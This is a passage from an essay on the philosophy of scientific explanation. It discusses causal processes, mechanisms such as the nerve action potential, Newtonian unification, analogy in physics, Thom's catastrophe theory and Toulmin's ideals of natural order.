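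Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a more serious difficulty in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. Scientists often prefer to explain a gas's pressure by its temperature and not by the motion of each molecule. But a description of every molecule answers more what-if questions, so if such answers make an explanation better, the molecular description should apparently always be preferred. Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's theory puts too few limits on the choice of variables, so it either cannot favour the higher-level explanation or favours explanations that are too abstract. Woodward has since replied that temperature and volume can approximately screen off the molecular details from the pressure. This shows why we may leave the molecules out once somebody has thought of temperature, but not how to decide which variables to consider in the first place.

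### From causal processes to mechanisms

A randomised trial can show that a drug speeds up recovery without giving any idea of how. Many people would say the trial leaves the most interesting part unexplained.

After Salmon gave up defining explanation by probabilities, he looked for a physical connection between cause and effect. A causal process, in his sense, can carry a mark, as a scuffed baseball keeps its scuff while it flies. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because if we distort it by holding a hand in the light, the distortion disappears when we take the hand away. Two causal processes interact when they meet and the meeting leaves both changed, as when two cars collide. On his account, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it and those that make it up.

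The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that tracing causal processes shows which things are connected but not which of their features matter. A cue ball that hits another ball transmits both momentum and a smudge of chalk, but only the momentum explains where the second ball goes. Salmon's own example of John Jones raises the same problem. The pills dissolve in Jones's stomach and enter his blood through genuine causal processes, but they have nothing to do with his not being pregnant.

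Salmon tried replacing marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge. But a billiard ball can have several of these, and we still have to say which one matters. In 1997 he conceded the point and suggested combining causal processes with statistical relevance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably won't work, because different causal claims can imply the same statistics. Intervening is a simpler way to find out what matters, since wiping the chalk off a ball doesn't change where it goes.

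Causal processes are not always necessary either. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, nothing passes from the gardener to the plant, so under a strict process theory her failure was not a cause. Interventionists count it as one, because watering the plant would have saved it. In Newton's theory, gravity also acts across empty space without any continuous process, and few philosophers would say that the theory explained nothing.

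Other philosophers kept Salmon's interest in how things work but turned to biology, which has few laws and many complicated parts. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and their activities, such as pushing or attracting, organised so that they produce a phenomenon.

A standard example is the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Pumps in the cell membrane keep sodium ions more concentrated outside and potassium ions more concentrated inside. The membrane contains channels, proteins that open and close as the voltage changes. When a stimulus raises the voltage to about −55 millivolts, enough sodium channels open for positively charged sodium ions to rush in. This raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels,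 and within about a millisecond the inside of the cell is positive.

The sodium channels then block themselves, and slower potassium channels open. Potassium ions flow out, taking positive charge with them, and the voltage drops to slightly below its resting level before the potassium channels close. Meanwhile, the incoming sodium has raised the voltage in the next stretch of membrane, where the same steps begin. The pulse doesn't turn back because the sodium channels behind it are still blocked.

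Someone who knew only that strong stimuli are followed by pulses could predict many pulses. The mechanism also explains why a stimulus well above the threshold produces a pulse of about the same size as one that barely reaches it, since the stimulus only starts the feedback between voltage and sodium. It also explains why pufferfish poison, which blocks sodium channels, stops the pulse.

### How much detail does a mechanism need?

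The steps above leave out a great deal, such as how a change in voltage makes a protein open. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley didn't know this either when they published their famous model of the action potential in 1952. Their equation for the sodium current is

I = g m³h (V − E),

where V is the voltage, E the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing, and g the greatest possible conductance. The quantities m and h vary between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane lets sodium through. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form m³h because it matched their recordings. The model reproduces the shape and speed of the pulse very well, but it doesn't identify the molecules that do the work. Craver therefore calls it a "mechanism sketch", which falls short of a complete explanation.

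If missing detail always makes an explanation worse, it is hard to see how much detail would be enough. The channels are made of atoms, and the forces between atoms affect exactly how the channels move. Critics such as Robert Batterman and Mazviita Chirimuuta argue that leaving out detail can sometimes improve an explanation. Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that a mechanistic explanation needs only the relevant details and can be complete without including the underlying physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "relevant" then can't mean everything that affects the phenomenon in any way, because that would include the forces between atoms.

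Michael Strevens has a more definite proposal, which is to start with all the physical influences on an event and remove or weaken every statement about them that we don't need to derive the event. If a rock breaks a window, the rock's exact weight affects where each piece of glass lands. But an explanation of only why the window broke leaves out the exact weight, because a slightly lighter rock would have broken it too.

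This suggests that the right amount of detail depends on what we are trying to explain. The sequence of channels opening and closing is enough to explain why a nerve cell fires. To explain why a particular mutation makes its sodium channels close too slowly, we need the structure of the channel protein. Craver is right that Hodgkin and Huxley left something unexplained, but it was more the behaviour of the channels than the shape of the pulse.

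### Unification

Newton had no mechanism for gravity, yet his theory is one of the most admired explanations in science. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that such theories improve our understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation.

Before Newton, the fall of a stone, the orbits of the planets and the tides seemed separate subjects. Newton's theory treats them all the same way. A mass M gives any body at a distance d an acceleration of GM/d² towards itself. We fill in M and d for each case and deduce the motion.

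For a stone near the ground, M is the mass of the earth and d is the earth's radius. The result is about 9.8 metres per second per second, the acceleration of a falling stone.

The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as the stone is, so its acceleration should be 9.8/60², or about 0.0027. We can check this, because a body that goes round a circle of radius r in time T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T² towards the centre. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away and takes 27.3 days to go round, which also gives about 0.0027. For a planet, M is the mass of the sun. Setting GM/r² equal to 4π²r/T² gives

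T² = 4π²r³/GM.

For circular orbits, this is Kepler's rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun.

The tides depend on differences in the moon's pull. The moon pulls the water facing it a little more strongly than it pulls the earth's centre, and it pulls the centre a little more strongly than the water on the far side. Each difference is about 2GMR/d³, where M is the moon's mass, d its distance and R the earth's radius. The oceans tend to bulge on both sides, so as the earth turns, many coasts have two high tides a day. The same formula explains why the sun has less than half the moon's effect on the tides, even though it pulls on the earth nearly 180 times as strongly as the moon does. The sun is so far away that its pull is almost the same on both sides of the earth.

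### Counting patterns

Newton's theory clearly unifies these phenomena, but it is hard to say how to measure unification. Counting laws doesn't work, because we can join Galileo's law of falling bodies and Boyle's law of gases with the word "and" to make one law out of two without understanding falling bodies or gases any better. Friedman tried to exclude tricks of this kind, but Kitcher showed that Friedman's solution had technical faults.

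Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern consists of an outline of a derivation with blanks in it, instructions for filling the blanks, and a record of which lines are premises and which follow from others. A pattern is more stringent if it puts tighter limits on which arguments fit it. For Kitcher, the best explanations belong to the set of arguments that derives the most conclusions using the fewest and most stringent patterns.

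This lets Kitcher deal with the flagpole without mentioning causes. We explain the sizes of poles, mountains and animals by how they formed and what has happened to them since. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we used the shadow pattern instead, we would lose many conclusions, since plenty of things don't cast a suitable shadow.

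Counting patterns is still a problem for Kitcher's account. The single pattern "P, therefore P" yields every truth. Kitcher can reject it because it isn't stringent at all, but then he needs to say how much stringency would justify an extra pattern, or how many new conclusions would justify a less stringent one. He offered no general rule and thought the answer would often be clear enough. It is clear for the flagpole, where the shadow pattern has no advantage to offset its faults. Two serious scientific theories could easily be harder to compare.

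Eric Barnes found a case where counting gives no answer even in principle. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so we can deduce the planets' positions next year from their positions and velocities today, or today's positions from next year's positions and velocities. Both derivations use the same laws and the same sort of information, so they are equally unified. But people usually think the present explains the future and not the other way round.

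A defender of unification could reasonably accept that fundamental physics doesn't distinguish between the two directions. But Kitcher can't accept this without giving up one of his main claims, that our judgments about causes come from our efforts to unify. If unification treats both directions alike, the belief that causes come before their effects must come from somewhere else.

### Explanations that cite no cause

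Theories based on causes or mechanisms have the opposite difficulty, because some explanations don't seem to mention a cause. Marc Lange's example is a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and facts about her hands or the strawberries would add nothing to this explanation.

In the eighteenth century, the city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler explained why. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she uses one bridge to enter and another to leave. So any area with an odd number of bridges must be where her walk starts or ends, and there can be at most two such areas. In Königsberg, all four areas had an odd number of bridges (one had five and the others had three each), so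 no such walk was possible.

Strevens argues that explanations like these still work by conveying causal information. A walker's steps are causal, but Euler's proof applies to every possible walk and doesn't depend on what makes anyone take a particular route.

In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), Woodward instead considers relaxing his account by keeping the what-if questions but no longer requiring the answers to be about interventions. Euler's explanation passes this weaker test because it shows that the walk would have been possible if the city had lost any one of its bridges. People can demolish a bridge, but the link between the number of bridges and the possibility of the walk is mathematical.

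In other cases there is nothing to intervene on. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, discuss Kleiber's law, according to which an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its body mass to the power of 3/4. A well-known derivation from the branching networks that supply the body, such as blood vessels, gives an exponent of D/(D + 1) for a body with D dimensions. The exponent would therefore be 4/5 if bodies had four dimensions instead of three, although no experiment could add a dimension to an animal. Saatsi and Pexton conclude that the what-if information gives such an explanation its power, whether or not that information is causal.

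But dropping interventions everywhere would bring back the flagpole problem. "If the shadow were longer, the pole would be taller" also answers a what-if question, and it is reasonable to say about a pole we can't see. Saatsi and Pexton make their case only for explanations of regularities. To explain why one particular pole is 10 metres tall, we still need something like an intervention to rule out the shadow as the explanation.

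## Do we explain by analogy?

Newton could treat the stone and the moon alike because gravity moves both. Scientists also compare things that have much less in common. Physicists have pictured a gas as a swarm of tiny billiard balls and light as something like sound, doctors describe the heart as a pump, and engineers compare artificial neural networks with brains. Such comparisons clearly help people think, but it is less clear whether they are part of an explanation or only a way of finding one.

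### A formula that fits

The English physicist Norman Campbell thought analogies were part of the explanation. In *Physics: The Elements* (1920), he divided a theory into two parts. The "hypothesis" is a set of statements about the theory's own quantities, and the "dictionary" connects these quantities with things we can measure. In the theory of gases, the hypothesis describes moving molecules, and the dictionary connects their impacts on the container's walls with the pressure of the gas.

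Campbell then made up a theory to show that a hypothesis and a dictionary are not enough. The hypothesis is that a and b are constants, while c and d are variables that always equal each other. According to the dictionary, a piece of pure metal has an electrical resistance of R = a(c² + d²) and an absolute temperature of T = cd/b. Since c equals d, R is 2ac² and T is c²/b, so

R/T = 2ab,

which is constant. The theory therefore entails that a metal's resistance is proportional to its absolute temperature, and for many pure metals this is roughly true.

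Nobody would accept this as the reason hot metal resists a current more than cold metal does. The letters stand for nothing, and Campbell picked the equations to get the answer he wanted. The statements about gas molecules, by contrast, resemble laws physicists already knew about how larger bodies move and collide. Campbell concluded that an analogy with known laws is "an utterly essential part" of any theory worth having.

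Campbell's made-up theory does lack something, but that may be unifying power rather than an analogy. It yields only the one law he designed it to yield, whereas the theory of gases also has consequences for diffusion, friction and the flow of heat. Kitcher could reject the made-up theory because it unifies nothing, without asking whether it resembles anything.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already taken the opposite view in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He mocked a book by Oliver Lodge that represented electricity with cords, pulleys, beads and toothed wheels, complaining that its readers found themselves in a factory. For Duhem, a physical theory is a system of mathematical statements that represents experimental laws as simply and exactly as possible, and mechanical models like Lodge's add nothing to it. He thought that as a theory improves, it comes closer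 to a "natural classification" of those laws.

Duhem had a much higher opinion of analogies as a method of discovery. The wave theory of light owed much to the study of sound. Georg Ohm arrived at his law of electric current by adapting Joseph Fourier's equations for heat, with voltage in place of temperature. But anyone can now test Ohm's law with a battery and a wire, and knowing that Ohm was thinking about heat does not make the law more accurate.

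James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism fits Duhem's view well. In 1861 and 1862, Maxwell pictured a magnetic field as a mass of spinning cells with little idle wheels between them. This picture led him to equations under which electrical disturbances travel as waves, at about the speed of light. By 1865 he could present the theory without the wheels. Physicists still use his equations without believing that the wheels exist.

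### Billiard balls and gas molecules

The British philosopher Mary Hesse opened *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) with a dialogue between a follower of Campbell and a follower of Duhem. She made the dispute easier to settle by asking which properties a comparison covers. Billiard balls are coloured and gas molecules are not, so colour belongs to what Hesse called the negative analogy. Both move and collide, so these properties belong to the positive analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of billiard balls that molecules are not yet known to have or lack.

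The positive analogy is enough to derive the pressure of a gas. Suppose that N molecules, each of mass m, fly about in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed u bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mu. It then has to cross the box and return before it hits that wall again, which takes a time of 2L/u. Its average push on the wall is the change in momentum divided by the time, or mu²/L. We add up the pushes of all the molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L², to get the pressure P. Since the molecules move equally in all three dimensions, the result is

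PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3,

where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. If absolute temperature is proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion, this is the ideal gas law.

The derivation ignores the size of the molecules. In 1860 Maxwell worked out what would follow if they had a definite size, as billiard balls do, and collided with each other. He was interested in viscosity, the drag between layers of gas that move at different speeds. Molecules that wander from a fast layer into a slow one carry momentum and speed up the slow layer. In a simplified form, the viscosity is nmvλ/3, where n is the number of molecules per unit volume, m the mass of each molecule, v their average speed and λ the average distance they travel between collisions.

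If we double n, twice as many molecules carry momentum between the layers. But each molecule also meets twice as many others on its way, so λ falls by half. The two effects cancel, so thin air should drag on a moving disc as much as dense air does. This result surprised Maxwell. In the 1860s he and his wife Katherine tested it by letting glass discs swing in air at different pressures, and found that pressure made almost no difference to the drag over a wide range.

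The billiard-ball analogy also misled him. If molecules were perfectly hard, viscosity would grow with the square root of the absolute temperature, but measurements show a steeper rise. If they were rough balls that could spin, half their energy would go into spinning. Warming a gas at constant pressure would then take 1.33 times as much heat as warming it at constant volume, but for air the figure is about 1.4. So perfect hardness and this way of spinning turned out to be part of the negative analogy.

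Hesse used cases like this against Duhem. The formula PV = nRT gives no reason to study viscosity, and we could alter it in endless ways to fit new data. A physicist who thinks of molecules as small bodies has a reason to try some changes before others. Maxwell's analogy also gave him some grounds to expect a strange result before anyone had tested it, which counts against the reply Duhem could make, that this is still a matter of discovery.

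Those grounds can be poor. Sound needs a material such as air to travel through, and physicists supposed that light must need one too, which they called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether and did not find the effect they expected.

Duhem was right that physicists would stop mentioning billiard balls when they explain gas pressure. They still describe molecules as moving and colliding, because they now believe that molecules literally do so. Campbell was also right that a theory without any content of this kind would be only a formula.

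### Thom's case against prediction

Hesse valued analogies largely for the predictions they suggest. The mathematician René Thom (2010) argued in *To Predict is not to Explain* that an analogy can make something intelligible even if it makes no exact predictions. In the book, a set of interviews with Émile Noël first published in French in 1991, Thom was defending his work on catastrophe theory, which classifies the ways gradual changes can lead to sudden ones.

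Thom began by separating understanding from action. A man who has climbed onto his roof to watch a flood understands his situation but can do nothing about it. Aspirin is an example of effective action without understanding. In Thom's story, which he did not vouch for, people noticed that damp weather made rheumatism worse, so they looked for a remedy in trees that thrive in wet places. The reasoning was absurd, but an extract of willow leaves relieved the pain.

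The aspirin story supports the book's title better than the flood story does. The man on the roof can predict that the water will keep rising and lacks only the power to stop it. The healers could predict that willow would help without knowing why, like Hempel's cook with her jar.

Thom connected prediction with action because acting requires knowing where and when something will happen, and this takes numbers. He thought exact numerical laws cover very few natural phenomena, and that we could almost define physics as the study of those few. In most other fields, he was willing to give up numbers if he could understand the general form of what happens. Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* quotes his view that the ultimate aim of science is to organise data in a structure that "subsumes and explains it", not merely to pile it up.

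Thom said that if science were only a collection of recipes that work, we would be no better off intellectually than a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. He called quantum mechanics "the intellectual scandal of the century" because physicists use it with great success but, in his opinion, have given up trying to make sense of the world it describes.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford is supposed to have said that the qualitative is nothing but poor quantitative. Thom replied with examples from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies features of shapes that survive stretching and bending. A circle differs from a disc because the disc includes the space inside, and more precise measurements would not make this difference clearer. The example shows that some exact knowledge is not numerical, but it does not show that such knowledge explains events.

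Critics told Thom that catastrophe theory was only a metaphor. He took this as a compliment, because he thought a metaphor was progress where there had been nothing before. He also believed that good analogies are strictly true. His example came from Aristotle, who said that old age is to life as evening is to day. Both are the last part of a stretch of time, and Thom found this shared structure as convincing as arithmetic.

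The analogy between old age and evening is true, but it does not explain why people grow old. Evening comes because the earth turns, and nothing similar happens to an ageing body. Noël pointed out that for the comparison to work fully, the dead would have to come back to life, as the day does. Thom agreed that they would have to if the analogy was to be circular.

Thom's comparison of the heart with a pump is much more useful. In both, a chamber contracts and pushes liquid out, and valves stop it from flowing back. If a valve leaks, the output falls. The comparison also suggests that blood must have a way back to the heart. William Harvey argued in 1628 that blood circulates, although he had not seen the tiny vessels that connect the arteries to the veins. Marcello Malpighi saw them through a microscope in 1661.

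Thom noticed that a similar comparison, between the lungs and a pair of bellows, explains how air gets into the body but not why the body needs it. People could not understand why until chemists had distinguished oxygen from nitrogen.

He also used animals to argue that more detail does not always bring more understanding. A cat has a huge number of cells, yet we find it easier to understand how a cat walks than how a single cell crawls, because the cat always has four paws while the cell can push out any number of temporary feet in any direction. Biologists who insist on starting with neurons and muscle fibres therefore make walking needlessly hard to understand. This is plausible, but the easy account of how a cat walks describes its legs and joints, so it is a simple mechanism rather than an analogy.

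### The cusp

Catastrophe theory is about systems that settle at the lowest point within reach, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. Tsatsanis (2012), in *On René Thom's Significance for Mathematics and Philosophy*, uses the term "control parameters" for the conditions that shape the valley. If these change slowly, the valley does too, and the ball moves with it. But the valley may become shallower until it disappears, and then the ball rolls into another one. Thom showed that with no more than four control parameters, valleys typically appear and disappear in only seven basic ways. Most applications of the theory have used one of these, the cusp, which has two control parameters.

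Let x be the state of the system, and let a and b be the two conditions. The height of the landscape at x is x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx. The system can rest wherever the ground is level, which means that the slope is zero:

x³ + ax + b = 0.

The resting point is stable if the ground curves upward on both sides of it, which it does when 3x² + a is greater than zero. A valley disappears when 3x² + a falls to zero. At that moment a = −3x², and putting this into the first equation gives b = 2x³. We can then eliminate x to find the values of a and b at which the system may jump:

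4a³ + 27b² = 0.

If a is positive, no real value of b satisfies this equation. There is only one valley, and x changes smoothly as b changes. If a is −3, the equation becomes 27b² = 108, so b is either 2 or −2. The table follows the system as b slowly rises from −3 to 3 and then falls back.

| b | x while b is rising | x while b is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| −2 | 2.00 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 |
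| −1 | 1.88 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| 1 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
| 2 | 1.00, then jumps to −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |

As b rises to 2, x falls gradually from 2.10 to 1.00. The valley at 1.00 then disappears, and the system drops to −2.00. If b falls back to 1, the system stays in the lower valley instead of returning to 1.53, and it leaves that valley only when b reaches −2. Scientists call this dependence on history "hysteresis."

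The cusp explains several things. A tiny change in b can have a large effect even though nothing else has changed suddenly. Between b = −2 and b = 2, two systems under identical conditions can be in different states because they arrived from different directions. The system never rests between −1 and 1, since there is no valley there. We can also use the cusp to answer the kind of what-if questions Woodward asks for. If we could raise a above zero, the same changes in b would produce no jump.

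The equation gives the resting points but contains no time, so we can't use it to work out how long a jump takes. It also doesn't determine when the system will jump. The table applies only if the ball stays in its valley until the valley disappears. If something keeps shaking the landscape, the ball may escape sooner. With enough shaking, it may nearly always be in the deeper valley, and it would then switch valleys at b = 0 in both directions, with no hysteresis.

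The number 2 means nothing in itself, either. Thom's theorem lets us match a real system to this equation if we can stretch and bend the scales on which we measure it. An engineer needs to know the properties of a particular beam to predict that it will buckle under a load of 500 kilograms.

Stretching leaves some numbers unchanged, and these provide a test. When b is zero, the two valleys lie at √(−a) and −√(−a), so the gap between them grows as the square root of −a near the point where they merge. Johannes van der Waals's 1873 theory of fluids contains a cusp of this kind. As a liquid and its vapour get hotter in a sealed container, their densities approach each other until they are equal at the critical temperature. The theory predicts that the difference in density is proportional to the square root of the number of degrees below that temperature. Very close to it, experiments give something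 nearer to a cube root.

The smooth landscape leaves out the fluctuations among the molecules, which become very large near the critical temperature. Thom thought the great merit of his theory was that it did not depend on what a thing is made of. The cusp does describe the general behaviour of the fluid, but we have to find out in each case whether we can ignore the material.

### Dogs, prisons and stock markets

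The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman gave catastrophe theory its name and proposed most of its famous applications. His best-known example is a dog that is both angry and afraid. An angry dog tends to attack and a frightened one to run away. A dog that is both may do either, but it is unlikely to stand calmly. Zeeman relied on the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's suggestion that we can read a dog's rage from its mouth and its fear from its ears.

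We can fit the cusp to the dog with invented units. Let positive values of x stand for attack and negative values for flight, let b be fear minus rage, and let a be 3 minus the sum of fear and rage. If fear and rage add up to 6, a is −3, as in the table. An attacking dog will keep attacking until its fear rises to 4 and its rage falls to 2. Once it has fled, it will not attack again until its rage rises to 4 and its fear falls to 2. If the two add up to only 4, the switching points are much closer together, and if they add up to less than 3, the dog changes its behaviour gradually.

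The dog model predicts more than sudden changes in behavior. On a simpler theory, a dog attacks whenever its rage is greater than its fear, so it would start and stop attacking at the same point. In the dog model, those points can differ. Someone could test the two theories against each other, but only with a reasonable way to measure rage and fear. Thom thought the dog model interesting but fundamentally qualitative, and said it was never meant to measure hostility.

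Zeeman and others also applied the theory to prison riots, manic depression, heartbeats and nerve impulses. In Zeeman's model of the stock exchange, investors who judge what companies are worth push prices up or down, and speculators who follow the trend make the market less stable. If there are enough speculators, a small loss of confidence can turn a rising market into a crash. When the theory was most popular, Thom received two or three new models in the post a week.

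The mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Héctor Sussmann attacked this work in *Claims and accomplishments of applied catastrophe theory* (*Nature*, 1977). They argued that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated what the theory had done for biology and the social sciences. Among other things, they objected to models that put numbers on qualities that have no natural scale, such as aggression.

Their criticism is strongest against inferring a cusp from a sudden change. By Thom's theorem, if a system has a smooth landscape and few control parameters, its jumps will typically belong to one of his seven types. The theorem does not show that a dog or a prison has such a landscape, and a sudden change is weak evidence that it does. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 also jumps and shows hysteresis, but only because somebody built it with two settings.

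Thom recalled three main objections to his theory and conceded a good part of each. One was that few systems simply run downhill to a resting point. Even a thrown stone does not, because it has energy of motion as well as energy of height. Another was that the theory assumes structural stability, meaning that small changes to a system leave its general behaviour the same. Mathematicians proved that typical systems in two dimensions are stable in this way, but the result fails in higher dimensions, which Thom said "wrecks the theoretical foundations" of his theory. He still hoped that a coarser kind of stability would survive, since the instabilities are often too fine to see.

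The remaining objection was that the theory makes no numerical predictions. Thom agreed, and said he had told Zeeman so nearly a year before the American critics did. Zeeman was more hopeful. According to Peter Tsatsanis's notes to Thom's interviews, Zeeman wanted experimenters to test his predictions because he knew scientists would not otherwise take the theory seriously. He later said experiments had confirmed several and refuted others.

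The dispute continued in the letters pages of *Nature* that December. Defenders of the theory could point out that its record was better in physics than in the fields Zahler and Sussmann had chosen. They could also argue, as Thom did, that a qualitative theory should not be judged by its numbers. Thom also suggested that applied mathematicians were hostile because they had a professional interest in equations they could solve. He may have been right about their motives, but that doesn't answer their objections.

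Catastrophe theory had gone out of fashion by the end of the 1970s. Thom admitted that it had failed as a social phenomenon, although other scientists had adopted its vocabulary. Zeeman's work on the nerve impulse in the squid had led to explicit equations, and Thom observed, in a remark that would have pleased Duhem, that once we have equations, we no longer need the catastrophe model.

### When does an analogy explain?

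Thom's starting point was a much better application than the dog. If a lamp shines into a cup of black coffee, the wall of the cup reflects the light onto the surface, where it forms two bright arcs that meet in a sharp point. This point is a cusp in the mathematical sense. Light follows Fermat's principle, so we know that the landscape is the time light would take to travel by each possible route. The state x is the place on the wall where a ray bounces, and a and b give a position on the surface of the coffee.

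Each solution of the equation is then a ray that reaches that position. Close to the cusp, three reflected rays reach every point between the arcs, and only one reaches each point outside them. The arcs are bright because two rays merge there. If the cup is round and the lamp is far away, the cusp should lie halfway between the centre of the cup and the wall, which anyone can check with a ruler. The theory also explains why slightly deforming the cup moves the sharp point but doesn't remove it.

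The same equation appears in the model of light in the cup and in Zeeman's model of the dog. For the cup, every letter stands for something we can identify without catastrophe theory, and the laws of optics explain why the equation holds. No one has found anything in the dog that corresponds to the light's travel time. Until someone does, the cusp is a precise statement that frightened, angry dogs switch abruptly between attack and flight, together with a guess about the mechanism.

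Tsatsanis approvingly quotes the claim that catastrophe theory can describe a process simply even if nobody knows its mechanism or which quantities matter. This is useful if the process is known to have a landscape of the right kind. Euler could ignore what makes people walk because his proof applied to every possible walk across the bridges. Likewise, if a coffee cup and a bending ruler both meet the conditions of Thom's theorem, their shared mathematics explains why they show the same pattern, but someone has to check the conditions for each.

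Hesse's account of analogy suggests a similar test. She distinguished formal analogies, in which two systems share only an equation, from material ones. In a material analogy, the parts of the two systems also resemble each other, and similar causal relations connect the parts within each system. The heart and the pump have such relations in common, unlike old age and evening, so we can use a pump to work out what a leaking valve will do to a patient.

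Even a good material analogy explains only where the two systems share causes. Teachers often compare an electric current with water in a pipe. Voltage drives the current as pressure drives the water, and doubling either one doubles the flow, as long as the water moves smoothly and the wire stays at the same temperature. But if we double the width of the pipe, 16 times as much water flows at the same pressure, while a wire of twice the width carries only four times the current at the same voltage. This is because water sticks to the walls of a pipe and moves fastest in the middle, whereas a steady current spreads evenly across the wire. Someone who understood electricity only through water would get this wrong, and to correct her we would have to explain how current flows in a wire.

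Thom would have resisted a test that depends so much on experiments. He complained that his critics confused experience with experimentation, for which French has a single word, and said he could connect nearly all of his work with everyday experience. But Zeeman already knew from everyday experience that dogs switch suddenly, and he chose the cusp because it has this feature. To show that the cusp explains the switch, someone would need to test whether the dog starts to flee at a different point from where it starts to attack, and whether the two points come together as it calms down.

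## What makes an explanation natural?

Someone who asks why an angry dog ran away usually assumes that a calm dog would have stayed put. Every explanation starts from some assumption, which people often call "natural". The word has three distinct meanings in debates about explanation. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used it for courses of events that a science treats as needing no explanation. David Lewis called properties natural if laws of nature should mention them. Particle physicists call a theory natural if it works without enormous numbers cancelling almost exactly.

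### Toulmin on motion

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Toulmin argued that each science has "ideals of natural order", and that scientists ask why something happens only when it departs from these ideals. His main example was motion.

Aristotle thought that everything tends toward its natural state. As Strevens describes it in *The Knowledge Machine*, inert matter therefore heads straight for the centre of the world, and any other movement of a heavy object needs something to keep it going. So Aristotle didn't have to explain why a cart stops when the horse stops pulling, but he did have to explain why an arrow keeps flying after it leaves the bow. His answer was that the air keeps pushing it.

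Under Newton's first law, an object stays at rest or moves in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. The arrow's continued flight therefore needs no explanation, but its slowing and curved path do.

A rough modern summary of Aristotle's view is v = F/R, where v is an object's speed, F the force moving it and R the resistance it meets. If F is zero, v is zero, so the object rests. Newton's second law gives a = F/m, where a is the object's acceleration and m its mass. If F is zero, a is zero, so the object keeps whatever velocity it already has. The state that needs no cause is therefore rest in the first equation and constant velocity in the second. According to the teaching notes of Intellectual Mathematics, Aristotle treated motion as fundamentally distinct from rest, a distinction absent from the modern idea of inertia.

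What we have to explain about the moon's motion depends on what we assume needs no explanation. In one second the moon moves about a kilometre along its orbit and falls about 1.4 millimetres towards the earth, compared with where it would be if it had continued in a straight line. Newton assumed that steady motion in a straight line needs no cause, so he had to explain only the 1.4 millimetres. An astronomer who thought that all motion needs a mover would have to explain the kilometre too.

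Toulmin had approached the same idea eight years earlier in an introduction to the philosophy of science. Dresow (2024) explains in *Toulmania '53* that Toulmin, who had attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures, treated laws as rules for drawing conclusions. Once physicists treat a statement as a law, they stop asking whether it is true and ask in what circumstances it holds. Departures from it become anomalies that need explaining.

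Snell's law, one of Toulmin's examples, describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. If light in air meets water at 45 degrees from the perpendicular, the law gives an angle of about 32 degrees in the water. No one asks why a particular ray follows the law. But a calcite crystal splits a ray in two, and one of the two bends even when the light arrives at right angles to the surface, where the law predicts no bending. This ray puzzled physicists from the seventeenth century onwards because it didn't follow the law.

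### Babylonian forecasts and Ionian explanations

Toulmin did not think prediction was the main aim of science. He contrasted the astronomers of Babylon, who made good forecasts, with the Greek thinkers of Ionia, who wanted to understand what the heavens were.

Babylonian astronomers found that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. They didn't need to know why to use this pattern for prediction. It holds because an eclipse requires a new or full moon close to one of the two points where the moon's path crosses the sun's. The moon returns to the same crossing point every 27.212 days, and new moons are 29.531 days apart. The conditions for an eclipse recur after about 6,585 days because that is the length of both 242 of the shorter periods and 223 of the longer ones.

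In the sixth century BC, the Ionian philosopher Anaximander said that the sun and moon were openings in great wheels of fire surrounded by mist, and that an eclipse happened when an opening was blocked. This was false, and nobody could have used it to forecast an eclipse. But he was trying to say what an eclipse is, and other people could argue with his answer.

In *The Fabric of the Heavens*, Toulmin and June Goodfield say that Babylonian methods made eclipses predictable but "no more intelligible than before", and that a person who used them could still think of the planets in any way at all. The blog Science 2.0 quotes the passage in a discussion of whether researchers who can predict how a genetic variant affects cancer risk need to know why it does.

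Toulmin and Goodfield were right that the forecasts were compatible with many interpretations. Babylonian scholars regarded eclipses as signs from the gods, and in the last centuries BC they still performed rituals against the evil of eclipses they could predict. So they did have an explanation of why eclipses happened, but it played no part in the arithmetic they used to predict them.

The contrast may also undervalue Babylonian arithmetic. Steele (2025), in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, reports that historians still disagree about whether Babylonian astronomy contained theories or only fitted numbers to observations. Specialists agree that Babylonian astronomy was science, while some other historians think science began in Greece. If the numerical schemes count as theories, Babylon is a less pure case of prediction without explanation than Toulmin supposed, although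 the schemes still include no account of what makes the moon go dark.

### Is it only fashion?

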